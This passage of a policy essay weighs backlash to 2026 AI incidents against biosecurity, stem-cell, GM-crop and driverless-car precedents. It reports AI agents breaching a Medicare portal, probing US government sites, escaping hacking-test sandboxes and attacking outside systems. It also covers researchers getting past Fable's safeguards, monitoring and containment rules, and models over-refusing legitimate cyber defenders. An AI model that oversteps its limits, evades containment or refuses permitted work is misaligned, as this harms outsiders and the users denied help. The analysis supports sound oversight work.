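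California instead sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit targets the right company and the right failure, and it needs no new statute. But a judgment could take years, and a ruling on whether OpenAI was careless in July won't set testing rules for other companies.

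In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November his government was planning tougher AI rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay seems more worrying than the breach. If a company can take three months to tell a government that its agent breached a public health data portal, there may be other cases that no government has heard about. A duty to report quickly would address this problem at little cost.

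The European Union loosened its AI rules in the same month as the break-in. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 27, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, and most were due to start that August. They will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A tool like the hospital dosing system would probably get the later date.

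The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, well before the incidents, and the postponed duties would not have covered OpenAI's test. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in 2025. But the break-in had been public knowledge for over a week when the amendment took effect, and it did not lead European governments to reconsider the delay. The amendment also added one new prohibition, on AI apps that make fake nude pictures of people, which began to apply on December 2.

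| | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive order of June 2** | Lets developers show officials new models before release | In force, but voluntary |
| **Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | Barred foreign nationals | In force June 12, withdrawn June 30 |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Requires an off switch and incident reports | Bill |
| **Sanders's bill** | Bans superintelligence | Bill |
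| **California's suit** | Seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in | Filed November 16 |
| **Australia's plans** | Tougher rules after the Medicare breach | Planned |
| **EU amendment** | Delays high-risk duties, bans "nudification" apps | In force since July 27 |

### Which view the record fits

People who fear backlash can point to the recall, which was hasty and too broad. But it came about because a few executives and security officials alarmed each other over the phone, not because fear spread through the public until politicians gave in to it, as Kuran and Sunstein would predict. Most of the public learned that there was a problem when Fable disappeared. The formal controls ended in eighteen days, while Kenya's ban on GM crops lasted ten years. The habit of asking the White House before a release is the part of June's response most likely to outlast its reason.

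The months after the July break-in look more like neglect. The break-in had the higher signal value, but it led to a lawsuit and some bills, while the June incident, which harmed nobody, led to the harshest order an American AI company had ever received. Some of that difference is reasonable, because only the June incident involved a product that could be withdrawn. But that doesn't explain why, more than four months after the break-in, no new American law governed how companies test their most dangerous models. Still, the Oil Pollution Act took much longer than that, so it is early to call this a failure.

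The third view fits best so far. Its supporters predicted that officials without suitable powers would crack down one month and do nothing the next, which describes June and July quite well. In June the Commerce Department could stretch an existing law to cover a product on sale, but nobody had a law that could be stretched to cover a test inside a laboratory. By contrast, California's motor vehicle department, which could restrict Waymo's licence and had staff who knew the cars, barred them from freeways but let them keep driving on other streets.

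Trump had also undone some preparation when he took office in January 2025 and cancelled an order under which developers would have given the Commerce Department their red-teaming results. In July, Kessler still seemed content with his powers. He told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal", and that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

The record is short, however, and the events of June may have another explanation. The government already had a testing centre and a new scheme for previewing models and, according to Anthropic, had been told of the launch several times. Officials may have distrusted the company or wanted to punish it, in which case better preparation would not have helped much.

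## Whether backlash stops AI safety research

The export order that took Fable 5 offline in June barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model, including any working on its safeguards. People who fear backlash often warn that a rule against a dangerous technology can stop the people trying to make it safer. A ban on the hospital dosing system would do this if it kept the ministry's engineers from running their test prescriptions. For AI there are only a few months of evidence, but American biologists have worked under similar rules for more than twenty years.

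### What the anthrax laws did to research

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them. The FBI asked which laboratories kept anthrax and got an incomplete list, because only those that had sent or received it since 1997 had to register. By June 2002, Congress had passed two laws to close this gap. They required every laboratory holding any of several dozen listed germs and toxins to register, and required background checks for anyone who handled them.

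*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the main attempt to measure the laws' effect on research, a 2010 study by Dias, Casman and colleagues. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and divided by research spending, then did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws didn't cover.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
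|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthrax** | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| **Ebola** | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| ***Klebsiella*** | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The laws can't explain why *Klebsiella* papers became more expensive. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would have risen by the same factor anyway, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Even those figures probably overstate the laws' effect. Funding for anthrax research rose sharply after the attacks, and a sudden increase in funding usually means fewer papers per dollar, because the extra money goes to weaker projects and to laboratories that take years to get started. Morse adds that research may also have shifted toward far more expensive work, such as experiments on monkeys in high-security laboratories rather than on bacteria in a dish.

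Scientists published many more papers on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, and more institutions took part. New researchers entered the field, though many soon left. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues than before, but fewer anthrax papers. The drop in joint anthrax papers was in work that didn't require live, virulent bacteria, so the rules on handling the bacteria seem an unlikely cause.

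Scientists who worked under the laws still had good reason to complain. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that permission to enter a top-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. About a decade later, newcomers waited six to nine months just to enter the laboratory one security level down, where they trained for the top one. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Researchers had to report the exact volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory.

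Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped design the first version of these rules, so he has an interest in defending them. But he also cites a survey in which 93 percent of the researchers who answered agreed that the government should regulate these germs, and their objections were mostly to the paperwork.

### Pauses on risky virus experiments

Gain-of-function research on viruses is a closer parallel to AI safety testing. Scientists alter a virus to see which changes would help it spread or make people sicker. Supporters hope this will show which natural strains to prepare for.

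In October 2014, after two accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the United States stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. (MERS is a severe respiratory disease related to SARS.) HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) planned a twelve-month review, but the pause lasted 38 months.

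The pause was officially narrow. It did not cover computer modelling, and officials said flu surveillance should continue. But the flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry told the government's biosecurity advisers that her order to stop work covered surveillance of circulating viruses, according to GBH's *Scientists fight for superbug research as U.S. pauses funding* (2014). In the middle of an outbreak, the pause also covered work on a small laboratory animal that could catch MERS and that scientists needed for testing treatments.

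Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the government paused 21 projects and later exempted ten. To get an exemption, a project had to be urgently necessary for public health or national security. If officials applied that test, nearly half of the projects should never have been paused, though the exemptions did let the government correct its mistake. Of the eleven that stayed paused, eight were on flu and three on MERS, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*.

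There is a strong argument that those eleven should have stopped for good. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told Scientific American that such viruses "have done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". He and the biologist Richard Ebright worried that a laboratory worker could catch one without knowing it and carry it out of the lab. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people would kill ten people on average, so it is worth doing only if what scientists learn from it saves more than ten. A surveillance project that doesn't alter viruses doesn't have to meet that standard.

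The pause President Trump ordered in May 2025 was much less careful. Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main agency for funding medical research, listed projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed the ones they judged did not qualify. The agency's leaders called the removals inappropriate and ordered a pause for the full list, according to OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The pause stopped more than forty grants. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis.

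Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so an escaped sample is unlikely to start a pandemic. A strain that scientists had made drug-resistant would be more worrying. NIH's leaders had some reason not to let the staff who fund this research judge its danger alone, but they could have asked outsiders to check the shorter list within a few weeks. Instead, forty projects were still on hold in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

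A policy announced that July bans federal money for seven kinds of experiment and sends doubtful cases to an independent reviewer. The paused projects must wait until NIH explains how it will apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to publish their guidance. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules, but he told Huxiu's source that the policy could be too loose or too strict.

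### Losing access to the model

AI researchers can study many safety problems on older or open-weight models, but they need Fable 5 itself to test whether its safeguards work. The June order threatened this testing most, but American staff and the government's testers at CAISI could legally continue it. The controls also ended after eighteen days. If they had lasted a year, foreign researchers would have had to find other projects, and some might not have come back.

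Companies can take access away too. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a scheme to give approved security specialists more help from its models than the public gets. Some researchers later said that OpenAI had revoked their access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. An outside tester who depends on a company's permission is in a weak position to criticise its models, regardless of the law.

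### When safeguards refuse defenders

After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

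The companies adopted those safeguards voluntarily, so this isn't an example of regulatory backlash. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards. But government pressure can make the problem worse, as it did after the June order, when Anthropic added a classifier that blocked harmless requests more often.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse defenders. They took 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The three models they examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, refused 12 percent of the requests overall. Anthropic's refused most often, at 19.5 percent, and Meta's least, at 6.6 percent. The wording mattered a great deal:

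| | Refusals with it | Refusals without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers' vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload"** | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| **A statement that the user has permission** | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| **A statement of permission, in requests that use attackers' vocabulary** | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Students who explained themselves got less help, perhaps because they did so mainly when asking for something sensitive. To test this, Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests without the statement of permission, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Part of that fall could be luck, since a model that refuses once may agree when asked again. But attackers often pretend to have permission, so a model may well have learned to distrust anyone who mentions it.

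The models refused students' requests most often when asked to make a system harder to attack (44 percent) or to analyse malicious software (34 percent). Because these figures count vague answers as refusals and all three models date from 2024, they are a poor guide to how often today's models refuse. For instance, the models in the study never refused to analyse a log, but two years later Hugging Face could not get models to do so.

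Refusals matter more when an AI agent does the defending. A student can rephrase a question, but an agent may simply fail. If each step has a 12 percent chance of refusal, a task with ten steps has roughly a 70 percent chance of at least one. (Refusals tend to cluster on the same kinds of task, so the true figure would vary a lot from one job to another.)

In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, after many had complained of high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This should help security firms that already have approval, but it won't help a company that comes under attack before applying for approval.

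### When a pause covers testing as well

OpenAI stopped some of its research three times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, just after the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running its newest models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release. By then OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had committed in its own rules to pause at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

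OpenAI's third pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents had found developer keys for government data.

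Companies evaluate models to find out what they can do. Pausing evaluation of an unreleased model adds little danger if training pauses too, because the danger of an untested model comes mostly from training it further or letting people use it. If a company pauses both for eleven days, it learns nothing during that time about a model that isn't changing. Stopping tests of a model that millions of people already use would be much worse, and a law that paused "training and evaluation" without distinguishing the two cases could stop those tests too.

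A pause can also lead to more safety work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems before other projects. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.) In April, Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month. Staff checked the tasks during the pause and found problems in more than 10 percent, such as letting a model pass by cheating, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training models to protecting them.

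These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies want to look careful. They also chose when to stop and which work to restart first. An outside official who ordered a pause would know much less about which projects mattered for safety, and might do what NIH's leaders did with the tuberculosis grants.

### When reporting a flaw is costly

Researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards in June and reported the flaw. Within days, the government had forced two models off the market, though Anthropic's tests suggested that the flaw was minor. Nobody punished the researchers, but companies that saw this happen might become less willing to let outsiders test their safeguards.

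Individuals can have more to lose. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut who kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that threatened his plans for a military career. Morse cites a survey in which many researchers worried that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers, which gives them a good reason not to mention a missing vial.

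Fear of backlash does not seem to have stopped the large AI laboratories from reporting incidents so far. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30. Britain's AI Security Institute reported one from its own tests on August 4. But these are large organisations with lawyers, and each may have expected to look worse if someone else reported the incidents first. A student who tries to get past a model's safeguards may be violating the company's terms of use. Longpre and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of lawsuits and suspended accounts discourages this kind of testing.

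### Accidents during safety tests

The incidents that Anthropic and the British institute reported, and the break-in at Hugging Face, all happened during tests of how well models could hack. Testers switch off a model's safeguards to see everything it can do. The tests favour models that keep looking for ways around obstacles, and testers may run the tests thousands of times. If a model gets out and attacks somebody in only one run in 10,000, a series of 5,000 runs still has about a 40 percent chance of at least one attack.

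| | How the models reached outside systems | What might have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's test, July** | Used an unknown flaw in the test environment | Stronger isolation, live monitoring |
| **Anthropic's three incidents, reported July 30** | An outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake | Checking the connection before the test |
| **British institute's test, reported August 4** | Testers had given the model internet access on purpose | Live monitoring, clear limits on targets |

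Anthropic thinks its models were partly to blame, because they were willing to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. But testers had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models may have kept treating systems as simulated after reaching real ones. In one case the made-up target had the same name as a real website.

It is hard to write a law that handles safety testing well. If legislators exempt testing, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, the law does not cover the setting where several of the year's worst accidents happened. If they treat a test like any other use of a model, a company could face a shutdown for testing whether its model was dangerous, while a rival that did no testing would avoid that risk.

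### Containment standards

Safety rules in biology apply to research too, and they are stricter for more dangerous work. Laboratories work at one of four containment levels, and a draft policy from NIH (2026) would require them to report every incident at the top two, even a possible exposure. At the second-lowest level, they would have to report only some incidents. NIH can enforce this because it pays for the research. AI companies don't need its grants, so a government would have to pass a law to impose similar rules on them.

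Such a law could start from rules that companies have already written. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to cut off internet access by default and to check that it is off before each evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. Testers should confirm that each task can be solved, because a model that can't solve a task is more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment. They should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false.

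Anthropic also wants a monitor that ends the test if the model goes out of bounds. Speed matters because a model can do a lot of damage in an hour. Anthropic's own monitor is meant to block a suspicious action before it happens. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a possible problem, and its staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the work.

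OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it watches. At that rate, a small tester that can afford 1,200 unmonitored runs could afford 1,000 monitored ones. If one unmonitored run in 10,000 would attack an outsider, 1,200 of them would have about an 11 percent chance of including an attack, and giving up 200 runs to remove most of that risk seems reasonable. But if the rules raised costs as much as the anthrax laws may have raised the cost of anthrax research, the tester could afford only about 320 runs and would miss many more flaws. Anthrax research grew despite its higher costs because Congress paid for it. Small AI testers would need similar help, perhaps from the companies whose models they test.

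### Licensed testers

A government could also license testers, as the US does for people who work with anthrax. By the end of 2012, the US had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 institutions. Licensed testers could use models without safeguards, and a company couldn't withdraw their access for reporting findings it disliked. Officials could check each person, whereas the June order barred everyone who wasn't American.

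The main risk of requiring licences for AI safety research is delay. If a researcher has to wait nine months to study a model, the company may have replaced it by then, whereas a virus would still be worth studying after the same wait. Licences should therefore last for years and cover new models automatically. No one should need a licence to report a flaw they found during ordinary use, because a programmer may notice something that every licensed expert missed.

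### Protection for people who report flaws

Legal protection would help researchers without a licence. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges against people who look for security flaws in good faith and try to avoid doing harm. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing these people or closing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to do neither when researchers follow agreed rules.

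The protection should cover a tester who followed the containment standard and reported a problem promptly, but whoever ran the test should still pay for any damage to outsiders. Otherwise, OpenAI could answer Hugging Face by saying it had only been running a test. This rule would give the tester a reason to report an escape at once and the company a reason to prevent it.

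## Whether backlash moves work abroad

A company that dislikes one country's rules can move its work to another. Critics of strict rules often predict this, and warn that the stricter country will lose the jobs while the danger continues elsewhere. This is one form of displacement, in which restricted work moves to another place, firm or product instead of ending.

Suppose the minister bans the dosing system for a year. The supplier might move its engineers to Singapore, or keep them at home and test new versions in Singapore's hospitals. Nurses might start asking a foreign chatbot for doses. Or the supplier might threaten to leave and then stay. These outcomes do different kinds of harm, though people often confuse them. If the engineers move, the country loses jobs and tax revenue. If the trials move, Singapore's children bear the risk. The chatbot could leave the country's own children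 worse off than before the ban. An empty threat does no harm unless the minister gives in to it.

### Stem cells after 2001

The best measurements of whether restrictions move work abroad come from one that was not a response to an accident. In 1998, American scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Because obtaining them usually destroys an embryo, President Bush limited federal funding in August 2001 to research on cell lines that already existed.

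*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 early stem cell papers, separating American authors from foreign ones. Science was spreading to other countries anyway, so the study made the same count for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became a hot field at about the same time and that no policy restricted.

| | American output compared with what they expected |
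|---|---|
| **2001** | 51% lower |
| **2002–2003** | 59% lower |
| **2004–2007** | 29% lower |
| **2007 alone** | No significant difference |

The recovery came mainly from the top 25 American universities, which found other funding, and from Americans who worked with foreign colleagues. Scientists at less prestigious universities recovered less.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. They identified 1,847 papers on the cells up to 2010 and compared countries' shares with their shares of similar fields:

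| Share of papers | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| **Countries with permissive rules** | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| **Countries with restrictive rules** | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on the cells in the first five years, so even a sharp drop in American papers in 2002 would barely change the American total through 2010. Furman and colleagues' method is better at detecting changes in the early years, but it counts papers that cite stem cell research, some of which are not stem cell research themselves.

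Countries such as Germany and Italy, which typically banned the research, fell much further behind than the United States, which only withheld federal money. Public disapproval may explain part of that gap, since it could discourage scientists as well as lead to bans. American scientists could get funding from their states, which provided $250 million in 2007, and the work became concentrated in California and Massachusetts. They also chose partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the fields used for comparison.

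Some of the work that Bush objected to did move abroad. The American share of papers on creating new embryonic stem cell lines fell after 2001, while countries with permissive rules did more of this work. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told one interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

### Crop trials and BASF

Field trials stayed legal when Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops, but companies and universities gave up most of them. Applications for trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, according to the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008). They rose to 111 in 2007, partly because new countries had joined the EU.

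American field trials of GM crops peaked in 2002, at 1,141, just as European ones reached their low. The timing is weak evidence that trials moved to America, because American numbers had been growing fast since the late 1980s. The two counts are also hard to compare, because most American trials needed a new application every year, while the average European application covered almost four years. Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003) reported that around 22 percent of respondents to a Commission survey gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling research projects. Vandals had also destroyed many trials.

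Much of the lost work probably ended instead of moving abroad, because a German university usually can't plant its maize in the United States as a company like Monsanto can. Public research institutes made about half of the European applications early in the decade but only 15 percent in 2007, while the share from large companies rose to almost 80 percent.

The chemical company BASF spent 13 years getting European approval for Amflora, a potato that makes starch for industry, and had to put its test fields under constant guard. In January 2012 it announced that it would move its plant science headquarters from Germany to North Carolina, affecting about 140 jobs, according to DW's *Giving in?* (2012). Many of those jobs were to move to the United States, Berlin or Belgium. BASF still planned to do research in Berlin and Ghent, according to Spudman (2012), a trade magazine for potato growers.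 It also dropped the crops it had intended only for Europe, including a potato that resists late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine.

BASF blamed consumers and farmers as well as politicians for its move, so faster approvals alone might not have kept its plant science headquarters in Germany. European trials of older kinds of GM crop never recovered. Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), from a group critical of the technology, reports very few new applications for them in recent years, and only about 100 European trials of gene-edited plants since 2016. American stem cell research recovered in about six years because scientists found other funders, whereas European seed companies had few willing customers.

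### Amazon's drone tests

In March 2015 Amazon was testing delivery drones at a secret site in British Columbia, about 2,000 feet from the American border. It had complained that the Federal Aviation Administration was too slow and said it would take its tests abroad, as Weiss (2015) recounts in *Amazon Conducts Drone Testing in Canada While U.S. Laws Move Slowly*. The next year Britain let Amazon test flights beyond the operator's sight and flights in which one person controlled several drones, according to Amazon's *New Programme Will Explore the Safe Use of Drones for Delivery* (2016).

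Amazon made a trial drone delivery to a customer near Cambridge, England, in December 2016, but it launched its commercial service in the United States. It didn't bring the service to Britain until 2026, when deliveries began in Darlington (in February according to Amazon's website, or May according to DroneXL). The Darlington service is still a trial, limited to 100 deliveries a day. The United States lost some test flights and perhaps some time, but Amazon launched the business there because most of its customers were American.

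### Uber in Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing driverless cars in San Francisco without the permit that 20 other companies had obtained. It argued that its cars didn't need one because they couldn't yet drive themselves continuously, although it advertised them as "self-driving". After a week of talks, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it would revoke the registrations of all 16 cars, and invited Uber to apply for the permit. Uber refused and shipped the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*).

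On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the person behind the wheel, who was watching a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

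In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and seldom checked footage from the camera facing the operator. It had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system working, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

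The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Arizona had no special requirements for companies that kept a person in the car, and Uber never filed an application there. But California's permit might not have saved Herzberg either. California required special training for operators, earlier tests in controlled conditions, and an operator who watched the road. Uber's own rules already banned operators from using phones. The permit's main conditions, as the NTSB describes them, didn't include a second operator or working factory automatic braking. A permit would have made Uber explain its training to a regulator, which might have helped, but Uber's choices seem to have mattered much more than Arizona's.

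Pennsylvania came closer to the right rule. In its July 2018 guidance, written with the Tempe crash in mind, the state asks for a second operator or extra training in any car tested above 25 miles an hour. Before the crash, Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania had no guidance then.

California's permit rule moved the risk from San Francisco to Tempe, so critics are right that displacement can hurt people. But if California had not enforced the rule, the same company would have run the same cars on San Francisco's streets. The rule also did not drive all driverless cars out of the state. By January 2019, California had approved 62 permits for tests with an operator, and all six companies testing in Pennsylvania had applied for a voluntary permit.

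### The argument that pausing AI backfires

For AI, the fear is that the work will go to people who are less careful. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's 2023 survey of the debate, summarizes the argument that if America pauses and China doesn't, China will catch up while America makes no progress. Within a country, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause mainly slows the most careful companies.

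Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a fuller case the same year in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She expected the least cautious researchers to move to countries without a pause. She also expected safety research to stall wherever the pause applied, because researchers would have no new models to test their ideas on, and plausible mistakes would become accepted views.

How much a pause reduces a country's lead depends heavily on its length. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. An eleven-day pause, like OpenAI's in the autumn of 2026, uses up about 6 percent of that lead, whereas a year's halt leaves them six months behind if Chinese developers keep up their pace. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, as American officials accused Moonshot of doing, an American halt would slow them down too. The risk of losing the lead is a strong argument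 against a long halt in one country, but a weak one against a two-week pause or a reporting rule.

### What an AI company could take with it

Uber could move its tests in a few days because it had only 16 cars. A developer of frontier models needs data centres full of specialised chips and an enormous supply of electricity, which take years to build. It could rent computing power abroad, but few countries have enough to spare, and the US government already controls where the best chips may go. Staff can move more easily, though many have families and some need visas. Furman and colleagues didn't count emigrants, but the stem cell scientists they interviewed described finding new funding and foreign partners, which is easier than emigrating.

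A company can avoid a rule on making a product by moving the work, but a rule on selling it is harder to escape because the customers don't move. Uber avoided California's rule by moving its test cars elsewhere. A company that sells a chatbot in France has to follow European law wherever its engineers sit, so moving them abroad would gain it little unless it also gave up the French market.

That may be why threats to leave are more common than departures. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and that September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. The Act passed in 2024, and OpenAI still sells to Europeans. Companies do sometimes hold back a product. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release a new image-handling model in the EU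 because the rules were too unpredictable. Amazon did carry out its threat over drones, but it could fly them in Canada and keep its American customers.

A laboratory that moved abroad wouldn't necessarily find looser rules, either. American companies are unlikely to move to China, where export controls would cut them off from the best chips. Since 2023 most companies in China have had to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, with close attention to what it says about politics. But those rules exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they seem to leave the same gap that OpenAI's internal test exposed in America. The legal scholar Angela Zhang has called China's approach "strategically lenient", meaning that officials take care not to slow domestic companies.

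### Switching to Chinese models

Users can switch models much faster than a company can relocate. When the June recall took Fable 5 offline, its users could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older models, so few needed a Chinese one. If every American model of that quality had disappeared, many more would have. Even a jump in the use of Chinese models that month would be hard to attribute to the recall, since they are often cheaper and new ones appear every few weeks.

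A slower shift toward Chinese models seems more likely. A Canadian firm that lost access to Fable in an afternoon has learned that the US government can cut it off without warning. It can't lose an open-weight model on its own machines that way, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. The firm might sensibly accept a somewhat worse model for that security.

The clearest case of switching that summer was Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after the July break-in. The switch resulted from American companies' own safeguards, not from any law. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. He accepts that a Chinese model could contain a hidden flaw for attackers to use later. He recommends that officials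 test how well each model attacks and defends computer systems instead of judging it by its country.

His example complicates the usual argument about displacement, because the foreign substitute made an American company safer. The model helped Hugging Face because it analysed real attack commands without refusing, and it could as easily have helped an attacker for the same reason. If strict rules drive a hacker from a monitored American service to a downloaded model that nobody monitors, the rules make the attack harder to spot.

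### When every country fears falling behind

Fear that AI work will move abroad can weaken safety rules even if no company moves. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. If China reasons the same way about America, both countries end up with fewer safeguards and neither gains a lead.

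A simple game shows when this happens. Suppose a lead in AI is worth 3 points to the country that has it and costs the other country 3. Each country that drops its safeguards also causes 2 points of expected harm to both, since an engineered virus or a runaway model won't stop at a border. One country's results are then:

| | The other country keeps its safeguards | The other country drops them |
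|---|---|---|
| **It keeps its safeguards** | 0 | −5 |
| **It drops its safeguards** | +1 | −4 |

Each country gains a point by dropping its safeguards, whatever the other does. But if both drop them, each ends up at −4 instead of 0. If a lead were worth only 1 point, each country would do better to keep its safeguards even if the other dropped them. In general, a country benefits from dropping its safeguards only if it values the lead at more than the harm its own deregulation does to it.

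Abiri argues, in effect, that governments have these numbers wrong. He thinks a lead is worth little because it doesn't last, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He thinks the harm is large, and counts in it help with biological weapons and, later, AI that nobody can control. He also doubts that dropping safeguards produces a lead, since clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.

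The last claim has the weakest support. He cites a pilot of a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks, in which 67 percent of participants said it had streamlined their work, but companies that volunteer are likely to be the ones it suits. He also cites a British scheme that let financial start-ups test products under a regulator's supervision, after which they raised about 15 percent more money. That is evidence that helpful regulators benefit companies, but it is little evidence about the effects of bans. BASF's 13-year wait for approval of its potato is still a fair example of rules driving investment away.

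The shrinking gap also supports his opponents in one respect, because a country that is barely ahead loses its lead sooner if it stops. How much a lead is worth depends on what AI turns out to do. A six-month lead in chatbots may be worth very little, but in AI that can improve itself it might be very valuable or extremely dangerous.

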